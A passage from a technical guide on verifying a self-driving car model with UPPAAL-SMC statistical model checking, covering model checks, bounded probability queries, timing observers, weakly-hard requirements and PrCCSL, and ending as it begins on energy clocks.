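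The method had not yet handled a full-size product. In the earlier paper *Simulink to UPPAAL Statistical Model Checker*, Filipovikj, Mahmud and colleagues also studied a speed limiter for trucks with 4,845 blocks, of which 2,835 were non-structural. They translated 94 of the non-structural blocks, which made up one component, the engine manager. SIMPPAAL supports only the block types in the brake model. For any other type, it inserts a default routine, so the output can look complete when part of the behaviour is missing.

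The validation by Filipovikj and colleagues is more thorough than that of the car, but each part has limitations. They compared the simulated output of every automaton with that of its Simulink block. They also used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the calculation routines meet written conditions, but a faulty routine can still pass if its condition is too weak. For the block that keeps a signal between two limits, the condition requires only that the output lie between them, so a routine that always returned the lower limit would pass. Their condition for rounding down is much better, because it requires a whole number that is less than 1 below the input, and only one number fits.

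The printed code for ordinary rounding shows why both kinds of check are useful. When the routine should round up, it stores the result in the input variable instead of the output variable, so an input of 3.7 would leave the output at its old value rather than change it to 4. This may be only a misprint, but the error would be easy to overlook on a plot of a slowly rising signal.

Filipovikj and colleagues also sketch a proof that, for blocks with fixed intervals, the automata include every behaviour of the Simulink model. The proof does not cover continuous blocks. The brake model has ten of them, so the evidence that the automata match the whole model comes from comparing simulations.

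A translation can also start from the architecture. In *Analyzing Industrial Architectural Models by Simulation and Model-Checking*, Marinescu, Kaijser and colleagues converted each of 25 EAST-ADL functions of a brake-by-wire system into two automata, one for reading inputs and writing outputs and one for the function's behaviour. The tool generated the input/output automata in full, but the engineers had to write the behaviour and choose the exponential rates. They found it difficult to keep the handwritten behaviour consistent with the richer Simulink version.

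### Checks before the first query

A faulty model can pass a safety query for the wrong reason. For instance, if the controller gets stuck in "straight" at a low speed, the car will never break a maximum speed limit. An engineer should therefore test the model before checking the requirements.

The connections are the first thing to check, because a missing one can make other tests meaningless. When Kang and colleagues exported their architecture, the port for the maximum speed limit lost one of its two outgoing connections, the one to the controller, and they had to restore it by hand. Comparing each connection in the original with the generated model would catch such a loss.

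The next check is for deadlocks, which are states that the model can never leave. The query is

A[] not deadlock

This is an exhaustive query, so it may not finish. According to David and colleagues, UPPAAL also disables exhaustive checking for models with floating-point variables that influence the automata's behaviour. The car's wheel speeds do this because the controller compares them with speed limits. The engineer can run the query on a simplified model with a few ranges of speed, and plot some runs of the full model to see whether any component stops reacting.

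The model must also let time advance. A loop of edges with no delay can repeat forever at one instant, so the run never reaches its time bound. Taking infinitely many steps in a finite time is called Zeno behaviour. David and colleagues describe a safeguard that stops a run if it passes through more than 100,000 states within 0.3 time units, but this may also stop a sound model whose integration step is extremely small. A run may also continue without end if the query's bound refers to a clock that can pause. A bound on the number of steps always ends the run.

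Two habits from ordinary UPPAAL cause trouble in a statistical model:

- A guard such as x == 3 needs an invariant that forces the automaton to act at 3. If the automaton may wait until 4, the probability of drawing a delay of exactly 3 is zero, and it never takes the edge.
- An edge must not lead to a location whose invariant is already false. Ordinary UPPAAL blocks such an edge, but UPPAAL-SMC rejects the model.

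If the engineer changes the time unit, every quantity that involves time must be converted. In the car model's unit of 20 ms, the camera's period of 700 ms becomes 35. Rates are easier to forget, but they change too. An acceleration of 8 per second becomes 0.16 per unit, and an exponential rate of 1 per second becomes 0.02. The unit must also be small enough to represent the shortest time that matters. In the brake-by-wire architecture of Marinescu and colleagues, the anti-lock function runs every 10 ms and has an execution limit of 0.645 ms, both too short to represent in a unit of 20 ms.

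The last check compares the new model with the original simulation. The engineer replaces the random signs with a fixed sequence, runs both models on it, and compares the speeds and the times when the controller changes state. It helps to write down the largest acceptable difference beforehand. Kang and colleagues simulated speed limits, turns and stops in both tools and concluded that the models behave in the same way, although they acknowledge they have no formal proof of the translation.

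Their published figures show why such a comparison needs numbers as well as plots:

- They give the wheels an acceleration of 8 m/s², but in their Simulink run the speed rises from 30 to 112 in 1.59 seconds. That is about 52 per second. At 8 per second, it would take more than ten seconds.
- They report that a stop takes 2.06 seconds in Simulink and that this satisfies R34, which allows 1.2 seconds.
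- They describe the inputs to the controller as arriving within a tolerance of 400 ms, while R48 allows 40 ms.

The third item may be a misprint. The second is more serious, because UPPAAL-SMC reported R34 as valid. Either the two models brake differently or the two tools measured different intervals, and an engineer would have to find out which before relying on that result.

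## Writing a bounded probability query

R34, the requirement on which the two models of the car seemed to disagree, gives the car 1,200 ms to stop after a stop sign. To check it, an engineer has to make several choices that its English wording leaves open. If one of them is wrong, the query usually still runs without an error message but measures something other than the requirement.

### The parts of a query

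A typical query looks like this:

`Pr[<=3000]([] not Observer.fail) >= 0.95`

The grammar in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* divides it into five parts, one of which is missing here.

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | `<=3000` | Each run ends after 3,000 time units (60 seconds) |
| Number of runs | none | Adding `; 100` after the bound would allow at most 100 runs |
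| Path operator | `[]` | The condition must hold throughout the run |
| State condition | `not Observer.fail` | A statement that is true or false at any one moment |
| Threshold | `>= 0.95` | The probability that the requirement must reach |

The bound can take three forms. `<=3000` limits model time, `c<=3000` limits a clock c (which might measure energy), and `#<=3000` limits the number of steps (edges taken). Steps have no fixed duration, so a step bound is unsuitable for a deadline in milliseconds. If the engineer adds a component with its own edges, the same number of steps covers less time. The bound must also be a whole number, so the time unit has to divide each deadline evenly. At 20 ms per unit, a deadline of 750 ms would be 37.5 units, which the query can't express.

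The tool accepts several other kinds of query:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `Pr[<=60](<> stopped)` | An interval for the probability |
| `Pr[<=60](<> stopped) >= 0.95` | A verdict on whether the probability reaches 0.95 |
| `Pr[<=60](<> a) >= Pr[<=60](<> b)` | A verdict on whether the first probability is at least as large as the second |
| `Pr[<=60](braking U stopped)` | An interval for the probability that the car brakes until it has stopped, within the bound |
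| `E[<=60; 500](max: speed)` | The average, over 500 runs, of the highest speed in each run |
| `simulate [<=60; 5] {speed}` | A plot of the speed in five runs |

A threshold test often needs fewer runs than an estimate. For one of the trains in their example, David and colleagues needed 383 runs to estimate the probability of reaching the crossing in time, but only 49 to 67 to confirm that it was above 0.2. But the engineer learns only whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

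An expected value can't replace a limit in a requirement. In the same example, the largest number of trains waiting at once in the first 20 time units averaged about 3.65, but you can't tell from that average how often five trains were waiting.

Published queries do not always follow the current grammar, so readers should check them before reusing them. Kang and colleagues print the query for R42 with the bound `≥3000` and a `[]` in front of `max`, neither of which the grammar allows. Older papers also put the number of simulations before the bound in a `simulate` query, but it now comes after.

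### Always and eventually

The tool checks each run separately. On a run from time 0 to time T, `[] φ` requires the condition φ to be true at every moment, and `<> φ` requires it to be true at least once.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) defines the same two operators with a bound T that can be a time or a number of states.

A run violates `[] φ` if φ is false at some moment, which is the same as saying that the run satisfies `<> not φ`. Every run therefore satisfies exactly one of the two, and their probabilities add up to 1:

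Pr([] φ) = 1 − Pr(<> not φ)

If 507 of 1,000 braking runs stay safe up to the bound, the other 493 are unsafe at some moment within it. Requiring `[] safe` with a probability of at least 0.95 is therefore the same as allowing `<> not safe` with a probability of at most 0.05, provided both queries use the same bound. The second form is useful for finding faults because UPPAAL's histograms include only runs that satisfy the property, so a histogram for `<> not safe` shows when the failing runs failed.

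Negating the condition but keeping the operator is a mistake. A run that is safe for 30 seconds and then unsafe satisfies neither `[] safe` nor `[] not safe`, so the probabilities of these two formulas need not add up to 1.

In a bounded query, "always" means only "until the bound". A longer bound therefore leaves more time for an "always" property to fail, and more time for an "eventually" property to be satisfied. Suppose a controller has a 0.95 probability of running for 60 seconds without a failure, and every further minute carries the same independent risk. Its probability of running for an hour without a failure is then 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. David and colleagues warn that bounded queries describe a system's transient behaviour, which may not indicate its safety in steady operation.

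A long bound makes an "eventually" requirement too easy to satisfy. For the braking automaton, the true value of `Pr[<=50](<> Stopped)` is 0.5. With a bound of 3,000 the probability is 1, but it would also be 1 for a car that took 50 seconds to stop. The bound must therefore equal the deadline in the requirement, even if all the other queries for the model use 3,000.

### From a sentence to a query

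To turn the English sentence of R34 into a query, the engineer needs five things:

- **Trigger:** the sign code is 5, abbreviated below to `sign`.
- **Response:** all four wheel speeds are 0, abbreviated to `stopped`.
- **Deadline:** 1,200 ms, or 60 units.
- **Scope:** every stop sign in a run of 3,000 units.
- **Threshold:** 0.95.

The last two are not in the sentence; Kang and colleagues chose them for the whole study. Images arrive every 700 ms, so the controller will normally receive another sign code before the 1,200 ms are over. The sentence leaves open whether the car must still stop if that code means "go straight". R34 contains no exception for this case, so the queries below require the stop regardless.

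One simple solution is to build a model in which every run begins with a stop sign. The deadline is then measured from time 0, and `Pr[<=60](<> stopped) >= 0.95` is the complete query. However, it tests only a single stop, and only from starting conditions the engineer has thought of.

In the full model, signs appear at random times, and none of the obvious queries fits:

- `Pr[<=60](<> stopped)` measures the 60 units from the start of the run, regardless of when the sign appears.
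- `Pr[<=3000](<> stopped)` accepts a stop at any time, including one before the first sign.
- `Pr[<=3000]([] (not sign || stopped))` requires the car to be stationary at the moment it detects the sign. (The symbol `||` means "or".)

R34 requires that whenever there is a stop sign, the car stops within 60 units, which needs an "eventually" inside an "always". The simple query form allows only one path operator, followed by a state condition. The tool evaluates a state condition from the current locations, variables and clocks, but whether the car stops within the next 60 units depends on states the run has not reached yet. UPPAAL's exhaustive checker has a nested query, "leads to", but that query has no deadline.

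### Measuring the deadline with a clock

The first way around this is to add a clock x and a yes-or-no variable called `pending` to the model. When a stop sign appears and `pending` is false, the model sets `pending` to true and resets x to 0. When the car stops, the model sets `pending` back to false. The query is then:

`Pr[<=3000]([] (not pending || x <= 60)) >= 0.95`

This condition depends only on the current state. It becomes false as soon as the car has gone more than 60 time units without making a required stop. Kang and colleagues use a similar query for slowing down (R33), with a limit of 120 on a clock in the automaton for driving straight. For R34, they use a separate observer automaton and require that it never enter its fail location.

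A second stop sign must not reset x while the first stop is still pending. Signs in two consecutive images are 35 units apart, so if the second sign reset x, the car could stop 95 units after the first sign and still pass. One clock is enough for any number of signs, because a single stop satisfies every pending requirement and the oldest has the earliest deadline.

### Using a metric temporal formula

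The second way leaves the model unchanged. Metric temporal logic gives each operator its own time interval and allows one operator inside another:

`Pr([][0,3000](not sign || <>[0,60] stopped)) >= 0.95`

The formula requires that at every moment from 0 to 3,000 time units, either there is no stop sign or the car is stationary at some point in the next 60 units. The 60-unit interval starts at that moment, not at the start of the run. No bound follows `Pr`, because the intervals determine how long a run must last. The formula grammar has no symbol for "if … then", so the engineer writes "not sign, or stopped in time".

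Poulsen (2015), in *Statistical Model Checking of Rich Models and Properties*, uses a formula of this shape for a wireless protocol. At every moment in the first 10,000 time units, a node involved in a collision must send within the next 4,000. To evaluate such formulas, the tool rewrites them as the run progresses. Suppose a stop sign appears briefly at time 100:

1. The tool now has two things to check. The "always" part continues for another 2,900 units, and the new obligation is `<>[0,60] stopped`.
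2. After 20 more units, if the car is still moving, the obligation has become `<>[0,40] stopped`.
3. If the car stops in time, the tool removes the obligation. If the deadline passes first, the whole formula becomes false and the run counts as a failure.

The tool checks the run only when the model takes a step. Poulsen gives an example in which a condition is true from time 1 to time 8, but the model takes no step between times 2 and 5. A formula that requires the condition at some moment between 2 and 5 is false, even though the condition is true for that whole period. For R34, it is therefore safer to give the model an edge into a "stopped" location than to rely on comparing continuously changing speeds, because the edge creates a step when the car stops.

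The formula is closer to the English sentence, but the clock is easier to inspect in a plot. If the two give clearly different probabilities on the same model, at least one does not express what the engineer meant.

### Deadlines that fall after the run

A stop sign at time 2,980 has its deadline at 3,040. In the query with the clock, the run ends at 3,000 with x at 20, so the condition has not failed and the run can pass. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (2023) also counts a deadline that is still open at the end as met.

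Counting open deadlines as failures would be worse. Suppose the car always stops in exactly 50 units, well within the limit. With one sign per image, roughly one run in seven has a stop sign in its last 50 units, so this faultless controller would score about 0.86 and fail the 0.95 threshold. Some logics allow a third verdict, "don't know", but Poulsen points out that it does not suit statistical model checking, whose calculations assume that each run either succeeds or fails.

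The better solution is a longer run. According to *Contracts and Behavioral Patterns for SoS* (2013), checking a bounded formula is meaningful only if the run is long enough to reach all the formula's bounds. R34 therefore needs 3,000 + 60 = 3,060 units. With the metric formula, the tool continues the run until it can decide the result. With the clock, the engineer lets the model set `pending` only during the first 3,000 units and raises the bound to 3,061, so that x can pass 60 even for a sign at the end of that period.

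The correction is small in a 60-second run because the last 60 units contain only 2% of the signs, but in a 120-unit run they would contain half.

### Runs in which the sign never appears

The requirement "if there is a stop sign, the car stops in time" is true of any run without a stop sign. Such a run is a vacuous success, which counts in the controller's favour without testing it. If each draw has a 0.1 probability of producing a stop sign, about 35% of ten-draw runs (0.9¹⁰) will contain none, and a controller that ignored stop signs would still pass those runs.

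Vacuous runs also hide partial faults. If the controller fails to stop in time for a given stop sign with probability q, independently of the others, a run with n draws passes with probability (1 − 0.1q)ⁿ. The threshold of 0.95 then allows very different values of q:

| Draws per run | Runs without a stop sign | Highest q that still reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 5.1% |
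| 86 (60 seconds) | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The threshold applies to runs rather than individual stop signs, so with one draw per run, a controller could fail at every other stop sign and still meet the threshold.

The 60-second bound makes vacuous success very unlikely for a plain stop sign, but not for rarer triggers. R16 concerns a stop sign that appears during a left turn. If this happens only when a stop sign directly follows a left-turn sign, about 42% of 60-second runs never trigger R16.

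A trigger may also never occur because of an error in the query. In the queries for R1 to R9, Kang and colleagues combine four conditions in each trigger, one of which is that a clock equals exactly 0. If the four are never all true at the same time, the requirement passes in every run. Their plots show turns and stops, so some of the situations arise, but their table of results doesn't show how often any trigger occurs.

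The remedy is a companion query that contains exactly the same trigger:

`Pr[<=3000](<> trigger)`

A result near 0 means that the simulations have hardly tested the requirement. Otherwise, the engineer can combine the two results. Let p be the probability that a run meets the requirement and r the probability that it contains the trigger. Every failing run contains the trigger, so the share of failures among the runs that do is

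(1 − p) / r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.65, this is 7.7% instead of 5%.

The companion query records only whether the trigger occurs. To count occurrences, the engineer can add a counter n to the model and estimate its average final value with `E[<=3000; 500](max: n)`. The query `simulate [<=3000; 100] {signType, speed} : 5 : trigger` helps the engineer inspect relevant runs by plotting up to five, out of 100, in which the trigger occurs.

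### Comparing two probabilities

For R26 to R29, Kang and colleagues did not set a threshold. R26 says that after a sign for a maximum speed of 100, the car should keep to a "safe limit speed". Their query compares two probabilities:

- that the front left wheel's speed is always at most 90 while the limit is 100;
- that this speed is always above 90 and at most 100 while the limit is 100.

The query passed, so the first probability appears to be larger than the second, but both could still be low. David and colleagues explain that the tool tests the ratio of the two probabilities. This ratio is the same for 0.98 and 0.49 as for 0.02 and 0.01. With the second pair, at least 97% of runs satisfy neither condition, and the car might break the speed limit in all of them.

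The comparison in R26 is also easy to pass. A car violates the second condition if it drives at 90 or less at any moment while the limit is 100, so a car that approaches the limit from a low speed will usually violate it. R28, the corresponding query for a minimum speed of 70, failed, but this does not show that the car ever drove slower than 70.

A comparison is the right choice when the order itself matters, for example to find out whether a new controller stops in time more often than an old one. A speed limit needs a threshold:

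`Pr[<=3000]([] (speedh != 100 || y <= 120 || topSpeed <= 100)) >= 0.95`

`speedh` is the current maximum limit, `topSpeed` is the highest of the four wheel speeds, and `y` is a clock that the model resets whenever the limit changes to 100. The 120 time units are the 2,400 ms that R33 allows for slowing down. Without this allowance, the car would fail the check every time it detected the sign while driving faster than 100.

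## Encoding timing requirements

R34 has one trigger and one deadline, so an extra clock and a Boolean variable are enough to check it. For the component timings in R46 to R51, an engineer usually adds an observer automaton for each requirement and leaves the car's own automata unchanged.

### The observer pattern

An observer receives the same signals as the car's components and sends none itself. It works in four steps:

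1. At the first event, the observer resets a clock x and starts waiting.
2. At the second event, it moves to a location called Check.
3. It leaves Check at once, for Success if x is within the limits and for Fail if not.
4. From Success, it returns to the start and waits for the next pair of events.

The query is the same for every observer:

`Pr[<=3000]([] not Observer.Fail) >= 0.95`

Kang and colleagues use this pattern for four kinds of constraint. One model unit is 20 ms.

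| Constraint | First event | Last event | Limits | In units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time (R46) | Sign recognition starts | Sign recognition finishes | 200–400 ms | 10–20 |
| Synchronisation (R48) | First of five inputs reaches the controller | Last of the five arrives | at most 40 ms | at most 2 |
| Period (R49) | Camera takes an image | Camera takes the next image | 600–800 ms | 30–40 |
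| End-to-end delay (R50) | Camera starts on an image | Sign code is ready | 200–600 ms | 10–30 |

Check has to be a committed location. Otherwise the observer draws a random delay there and misses any event that occurs in the meantime.

An event that never comes is a more serious problem. By Kang and colleagues' description, their observers for execution time, period and end-to-end delay read the clock only after the second event. If sign recognition crashes and never reports a result, the observer waits until the end of the run, never enters Fail, and the run passes. The query can close this gap by also looking at the clock while the observer waits:

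`Pr[<=3000]([] not (Exec.Fail || (Exec.Running && x > 20))) >= 0.95`

A run now fails as soon as an execution exceeds 20 units, whether or not it ever finishes.

### Execution time

Kang and colleagues exclude interruptions from the execution time in R46, so their observer has to pause its clock during them. The observer has two waiting locations, Running and Paused. The clock has rate 1 in Running (`x' == 1`) and rate 0 in Paused (`x' == 0`), where it keeps its value. The observer moves to Paused when the interruption begins and returns to Running when sign recognition resumes.

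| Model time | Event | x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sign recognition starts | 0 |
| 108 | Another task interrupts it | 8 |
| 115 | It resumes | 8 |
| 122 | It finishes | 15 |

The execution time is 15 units (300 ms), which is within the limits. A clock that never paused would read 22 units (440 ms), and the execution would wrongly fail. Such a clock could also let an invalid execution pass. If sign recognition runs for only 8 units (160 ms), which is below the minimum, but is interrupted for 4, the clock would read 12 units and the execution would pass.

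If the model contains no task that can interrupt sign recognition, the engineer can leave out Paused and use an ordinary clock.

### Synchronisation

If the sign code and the four wheel speeds arrive too far apart, the controller may combine a new sign with an old speed. The observer resets x when the first input arrives, records each input, and checks that x is at most 2 when all five have arrived. Kang and colleagues draw the observer with three inputs for simplicity. As with execution time, the query should also count a run as a failure if x passes 2 while an input is still missing.

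The difficult part is deciding which five arrivals to compare. Kang and colleagues compare the nth occurrence of each event with the nth occurrence of the others, which works if all the inputs arrive equally often. If the speed calculators report every 100 ms and the camera delivers a sign every 700 ms, the tenth speed arrives after about 1 second and the tenth sign after about 7, so the comparison fails even if the controller works correctly. The engineer then needs a different rule, such as requiring each sign code to arrive within 40 ms of the latest speed from each wheel.

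An observer must also detect arrivals reliably. Kang and colleagues' Simulink version detects an arrival by comparing an input's current value with its previous one, so it misses repeated values. The weights in their random sign generator give consecutive signs the same code 20% of the time, and a wheel that holds its speed produces no change. Their UPPAAL observers avoid this problem by using signals on a channel.

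### Period

Kang and colleagues' observer for R49 resets its clock at one image, reads it at the next, and then returns to its first location to wait for a new pair of images. It therefore checks the gap between images 1 and 2 and between images 3 and 4, but not the one between 2 and 3. A camera whose gaps alternate between 700 ms and 1,000 ms could pass every check. If each gap independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 65% of 60-second runs would pass this observer, but only 43% would pass one that checked every gap.

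The fix is to have each image end one gap and start the next. After the first image, the observer waits in a single location. At every later image it goes to Check, compares x with the limits, resets x and returns to the waiting location.

Another choice is whether the 100 ms jitter (permitted deviation) applies to each gap between images or to a fixed schedule. Kang and colleagues' definition limits each gap separately, so deviations can add up. A camera with a steady gap of 790 ms satisfies R49, yet after ten gaps it is 900 ms behind a camera that keeps exact time. If another component relies on a fixed schedule, the requirement should say that image n arrives within 100 ms of time 700n. *Formal Analysis of Non-functional Properties for a Cooperative Automotive System* (Kang, Huang and Mu, 2018) distinguishes "cumulative" from "noncumulative" periods. It is safer to rely on the formula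 than the name, because the paper's formula for a noncumulative period of 50 ± 10 ms also limits the gap between successive events, so deviations can still add up.

### End-to-end delay

R50 covers the whole path from the camera to the sign code, including any time an image spends waiting between the two components. Its observer is the simplest of the four. It resets the clock when the camera starts on an image and checks that the clock is between 10 and 30 time units when the sign code is ready. The clock must not pause here, because any interruption delays the sign code.

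R50 and R51 set different limits on the total delay of the camera and sign recognition. The camera may take up to 100 ms (R47) and sign recognition up to 400 ms, so R50's limit of 600 ms leaves 100 ms for transfer and waiting. R51 limits the delay to the sum of the two worst execution times, 500 ms, which leaves no time for transfer or waiting. If both tasks took their maximum time and an image waited 50 ms for a free processor, the car could meet R46, R47 and R50 and still fail R51.

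With one clock, the observer can follow only one image at a time. That is enough while the car meets its requirements, since images come at least 600 ms apart and each delay is at most 600 ms. But if a sign code takes 700 ms and the camera starts on the next image after 650 ms, the observer is still waiting for the first code and ignores the second image, so it may match a code to the wrong image. Counting failures, rather than stopping at the first one, requires a separate clock for each image in progress.

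### A weakly-hard requirement is not a threshold

If one image is late, the car can usually act on the next one. A weakly-hard requirement (m, k) allows for this by requiring that at least m of any k consecutive occurrences meet the constraint. For the camera, (19, 20) would allow at most one of any 20 consecutive gaps to violate the constraint. Huang and Kang (2019), in *SMT-based Probabilistic Analysis of Timing Constraints in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the idea to a 2001 paper by Bernat, Burns and Llamosí.

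Kang and colleagues define weakly-hard requirements in this way, but then translate them into the observer query with a threshold of m/k. For (19, 20) this gives:

`Pr[<=3000]([] not Period.Fail) >= 0.95`

The 0.95 is a share of gaps in the requirement but a share of runs in the query, where a run counts as a success only if it contains no bad gap.

A camera that is late at exactly every twentieth gap meets (19, 20) in every run, because any 20 consecutive gaps contain one failure. A 60-second run has about 85 gaps, four of them late, so no run is free of failures. The true probability in the query is therefore 0, and the camera fails the check even though it always meets the requirement.

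Random failures have a similar effect. If each gap has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 99% of gaps comply, but the probability that all 85 do is only

0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43

To reach the 0.95 threshold, the camera would need a failure rate of about 0.06%, or one bad gap in roughly 1,660. The requirement itself allows one in 20 if the failures are evenly spaced.

The translation can also be too lenient, most clearly when m/k is low. A requirement that tolerates more failures within a run gives a lower threshold, so the query can pass with more runs failing completely. Under (1, 2), the camera may miss every second deadline but never two in a row, and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the camera works perfectly in 60% of runs, but a fault at start-up makes every gap too long in the other 40%. The query passes, although the faulty runs violate the requirement from beginning to end.

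The published results still have some value despite these two errors. A run with no failures satisfies every (m, k), so if 95% of runs have no failures, at least 95% meet the weakly-hard requirement. A pass at 0.95 is therefore evidence that those runs meet a stricter condition than the requirement, provided that the observer checks every occurrence. It gives no information about the remaining runs, and a failed query doesn't show that the camera violated the weakly-hard requirement.

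### Counting failures in a window

A faithful encoding has to remember the last k results. In UPPAAL, a short function can do this with an array that it overwrites in a circle:

```
const int M = 19;
const int K = 20;
int[0,1] failed[K];
int misses = 0;
int pos = 0;

void record(int[0,1] f) {
    misses = misses - failed[pos] + f;
    failed[pos] = f;
    pos = (pos + 1) % K;
}
```

The array holds a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success, and `misses` is the number of failures among the last 20 gaps. Each new result replaces the one from 20 gaps earlier. In the period observer, the edge from Check for a gap within the limits calls `record(0)`. Two more edges, one for a gap that is too short and one for a gap that is too long, call `record(1)`. All three reset x and return to the waiting location, so the observer no longer needs Fail. The query becomes:

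`Pr[<=3000]([] misses <= K - M) >= 0.95`

The ratio m/k now appears only inside the brackets, as the limit on failures. The threshold separately sets the fraction of runs that must meet that limit, so an engineer could instead require 0.99 for the same (19, 20) constraint.

The array starts with zeros, which treats the time before the run as free of failures. This causes no false alarms in a run of at least k gaps. For example, if two of the first five gaps fail, the first full window of 20 contains both. A run with fewer than k gaps has no full window, so a (99, 100) requirement needs a run longer than 60 seconds, which contains only 85 gaps.

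An engineer can test the function on a fixed sequence before using it. In this test, M is 3 and K is 4, so the camera may fail once in any four gaps. An automaton replaces the camera and produces the gaps below. Gaps outside 30 to 40 units are failures, shown in bold.

| Gap number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A (units) | 35 | **41** | 36 | 37 | 32 | **29** | 35 | 36 |
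| `misses` in A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence B (units) | 35 | 36 | 36 | 37 | **29** | 32 | 35 | **41** |
| `misses` in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both sequences contain two failures. In A they are four gaps apart, so the first leaves the window as the second enters, and the count stays at 1. In B they are three gaps apart, so the last window contains both and the run fails. Testing both sequences also exposes the most likely programming mistake, a window of the wrong length, because a window one place too long would reject A and one that is too short would accept B. The query with `not Period.Fail` rejects both sequences at their first failure.

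The function counts failures but not how bad they are. A gap of 41 units and a gap of 400 both add one to `misses`, and a camera that stops working produces no further gaps and therefore no further failures. A second condition, such as `x <= 80`, puts a limit on any single gap:

`Pr[<=3000]([] (misses <= K - M && x <= 80)) >= 0.95`

For a camera with an independent 1% chance of failure at each gap, three reasonable-looking measurements give very different numbers:

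| What the engineer measures | Query | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no bad gap | `Pr[<=3000]([] not Period.Fail)` | 0.43 |
| Runs that meet (19, 20) | `Pr[<=3000]([] misses <= 1)` | 0.89 |
| Average number of bad gaps in a run | `E[<=3000; 500](max: total)` | 0.85 of 85, so 99% comply |

Here `total` counts all the failures in a run. The average is the right measurement if only the long-term rate matters, but it can't show whether the failures come one at a time or in a burst.

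If (m, k) must never be violated, the same counter can be used in an exhaustive check, `A[] misses <= 1`, as long as the model has only ordinary clocks. An array of 20 zeros and ones has over a million possible combinations, but only 21 of them contain at most one failure, so a camera that meets the requirement adds few states to the search.

### PrCCSL

Kang, Huang and their co-authors later used PrCCSL, an extension of the Clock Constraint Specification Language (CCSL), for timing requirements. In CCSL, a "clock" is the series of times at which some event occurs, and each occurrence is a tick. We call these event clocks to distinguish them from the clocks of a timed automaton. CCSL can derive new event clocks from existing ones, for example by delaying every tick by 200 ms or by taking the earlier of two events each time. A requirement is then a relation between two event clocks.

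| Relation | Holds in a run if |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | The two events always occur together |
| Subclock | Whenever the first event occurs, the second does too |
| Exclusion | The two events never occur together |
| Causality | The nth occurrence of the second never comes before the nth of the first |
| Precedence | As for causality, and the nth occurrences are never simultaneous |

PrCCSL attaches a threshold p to each relation. *Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* defines the probability as a share of runs:

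Pr(relation) = (runs in which the relation holds at every step) / (all runs)

Applied to R46, the language gives two causality relations: "start delayed by 200 ms" must not come after "finish", and "finish" must not come after "start delayed by 400 ms". To check them, the translation into UPPAAL-SMC gives each event clock a history h, the number of its ticks so far. The requirement becomes a comparison of three counts, which must hold throughout the run:

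h(start + 200 ms) ≥ h(finish) ≥ h(start + 400 ms)

If an image arrives at time 0 and the result at 300 ms, the counts are (1, 0, 0) from 200 ms, (1, 1, 0) from 300 ms and (1, 1, 1) from 400 ms, so the condition always holds. If the result never arrives, the counts are (1, 0, 1) at 400 ms and the run fails. Counting therefore detects the missing event, which a simple observer does not detect.

The translation also handles overlapping delays by creating a new automaton for each tick. Earlier UPPAAL encodings of the delay discarded a second tick that arrived before the first delay had ended. The delays measure elapsed time in milliseconds, so the paper's limits on execution time include time spent interrupted.

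Two details of the 2018 translation need care:

- **The unit of time.** One step is 1 ms, so a bound of 3,000 means 3 seconds, not 60. One of the paper's requirements gives the car 3,000 ms to stop after a stop sign. For any sign that appears after time 0, this deadline falls after the end of the run, so a late stop can't make the check fail.
- **The direction of an inequality.** For inputs that must arrive within 40 ms of each other, the text of *Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* correctly requires the count for the latest input to be at least the count for the earliest input delayed by 40 ms. The results table prints the inequality the other way round. If all the inputs arrived within 30 ms, the printed version would be false for the next 10 ms, so a car that met the requirement would fail. The table reports a pass, which suggests a misprint, but anyone who copies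 the query should turn it round.

*Formal Verification of Dynamic and Stochastic Behaviors for Automotive Systems* (Huang, Liang and Kang, 2019) replaces the 1 ms steps with continuous time, because the earlier version could treat two events a whole step apart as simultaneous. Its tool, ProTL, generates the automata and queries, with one observer for each relation. The paper also improves how periods are encoded. The 2018 version required the camera to coincide with an event clock that ticks every 50 ms, which allows no jitter. The 2019 version delays the previous image's event by 40 ms and by 60 ms, and requires the next image to come between the two. This checks every gap between images, including those that the pairwise observer skips. For R49, the delays would be 600 and 800 ms.

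The requirements are still not weakly-hard. Both versions for UPPAAL-SMC use the query `Pr[bound]([] not Observer.Fail) >= p` or an equivalent comparison of counts, so one violation makes the whole run a failure. In the 2018 paper's statistical test, k is the number of runs and m is the number that satisfy the relation, so these letters are not the parameters of a weakly-hard constraint.

Kang and Huang (2018), in *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier*, give the same notation a different meaning. Their probability is also m/k, but m is the number of ticks that satisfy the relation and k is the total number of ticks. This is closer to a weakly-hard requirement because it tolerates failures within a run, but it limits only the overall ratio, not the ratio in every window. Sequences A and B above both have six good gaps out of eight, so both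 would pass a threshold of 3/4, although B violates (3, 4). A requirement with p = 0.95 can therefore mean different things in two papers that use the same language and example vehicle.

To combine PrCCSL's delays with the window counter, an engineer has to tag each sign-recognition result with its image's number. A new observer for each image can then wait until the 400 ms limit, check whether that image's result arrived in time, and call `record` once. Because every observer waits equally long, the outcomes enter the window in image order. Recording a failure whenever the histories are in the wrong order would not work. If sign recognition lost one result, its count would stay one behind for the rest of the run, and every later image would also look like a failure.

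## Encoding energy requirements

The clocks in the timing observers either advance at the same rate as time or stop. A clock that measures energy has to run faster when the car draws more power, so the model uses a hybrid clock whose value is the total energy consumed so far, in joules.

### A clock that counts joules

Kang and colleagues calculate the energy that the car's motion takes from the battery as

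energy = ∫₀ᵗ a · v dt

where v is the wheel speed and a is a coefficient that depends on the driving mode. They rank the coefficients in this order:

braking > speeding up or slowing down > turning > constant speed

The energy automaton has a location for each of these modes, and each location sets the clock's rate. Left and right turns share a location because they have the same coefficient.

The integral of speed is distance, so the energy used in each mode is the coefficient times the distance covered in it. The short trip below uses invented coefficients that follow the published order.

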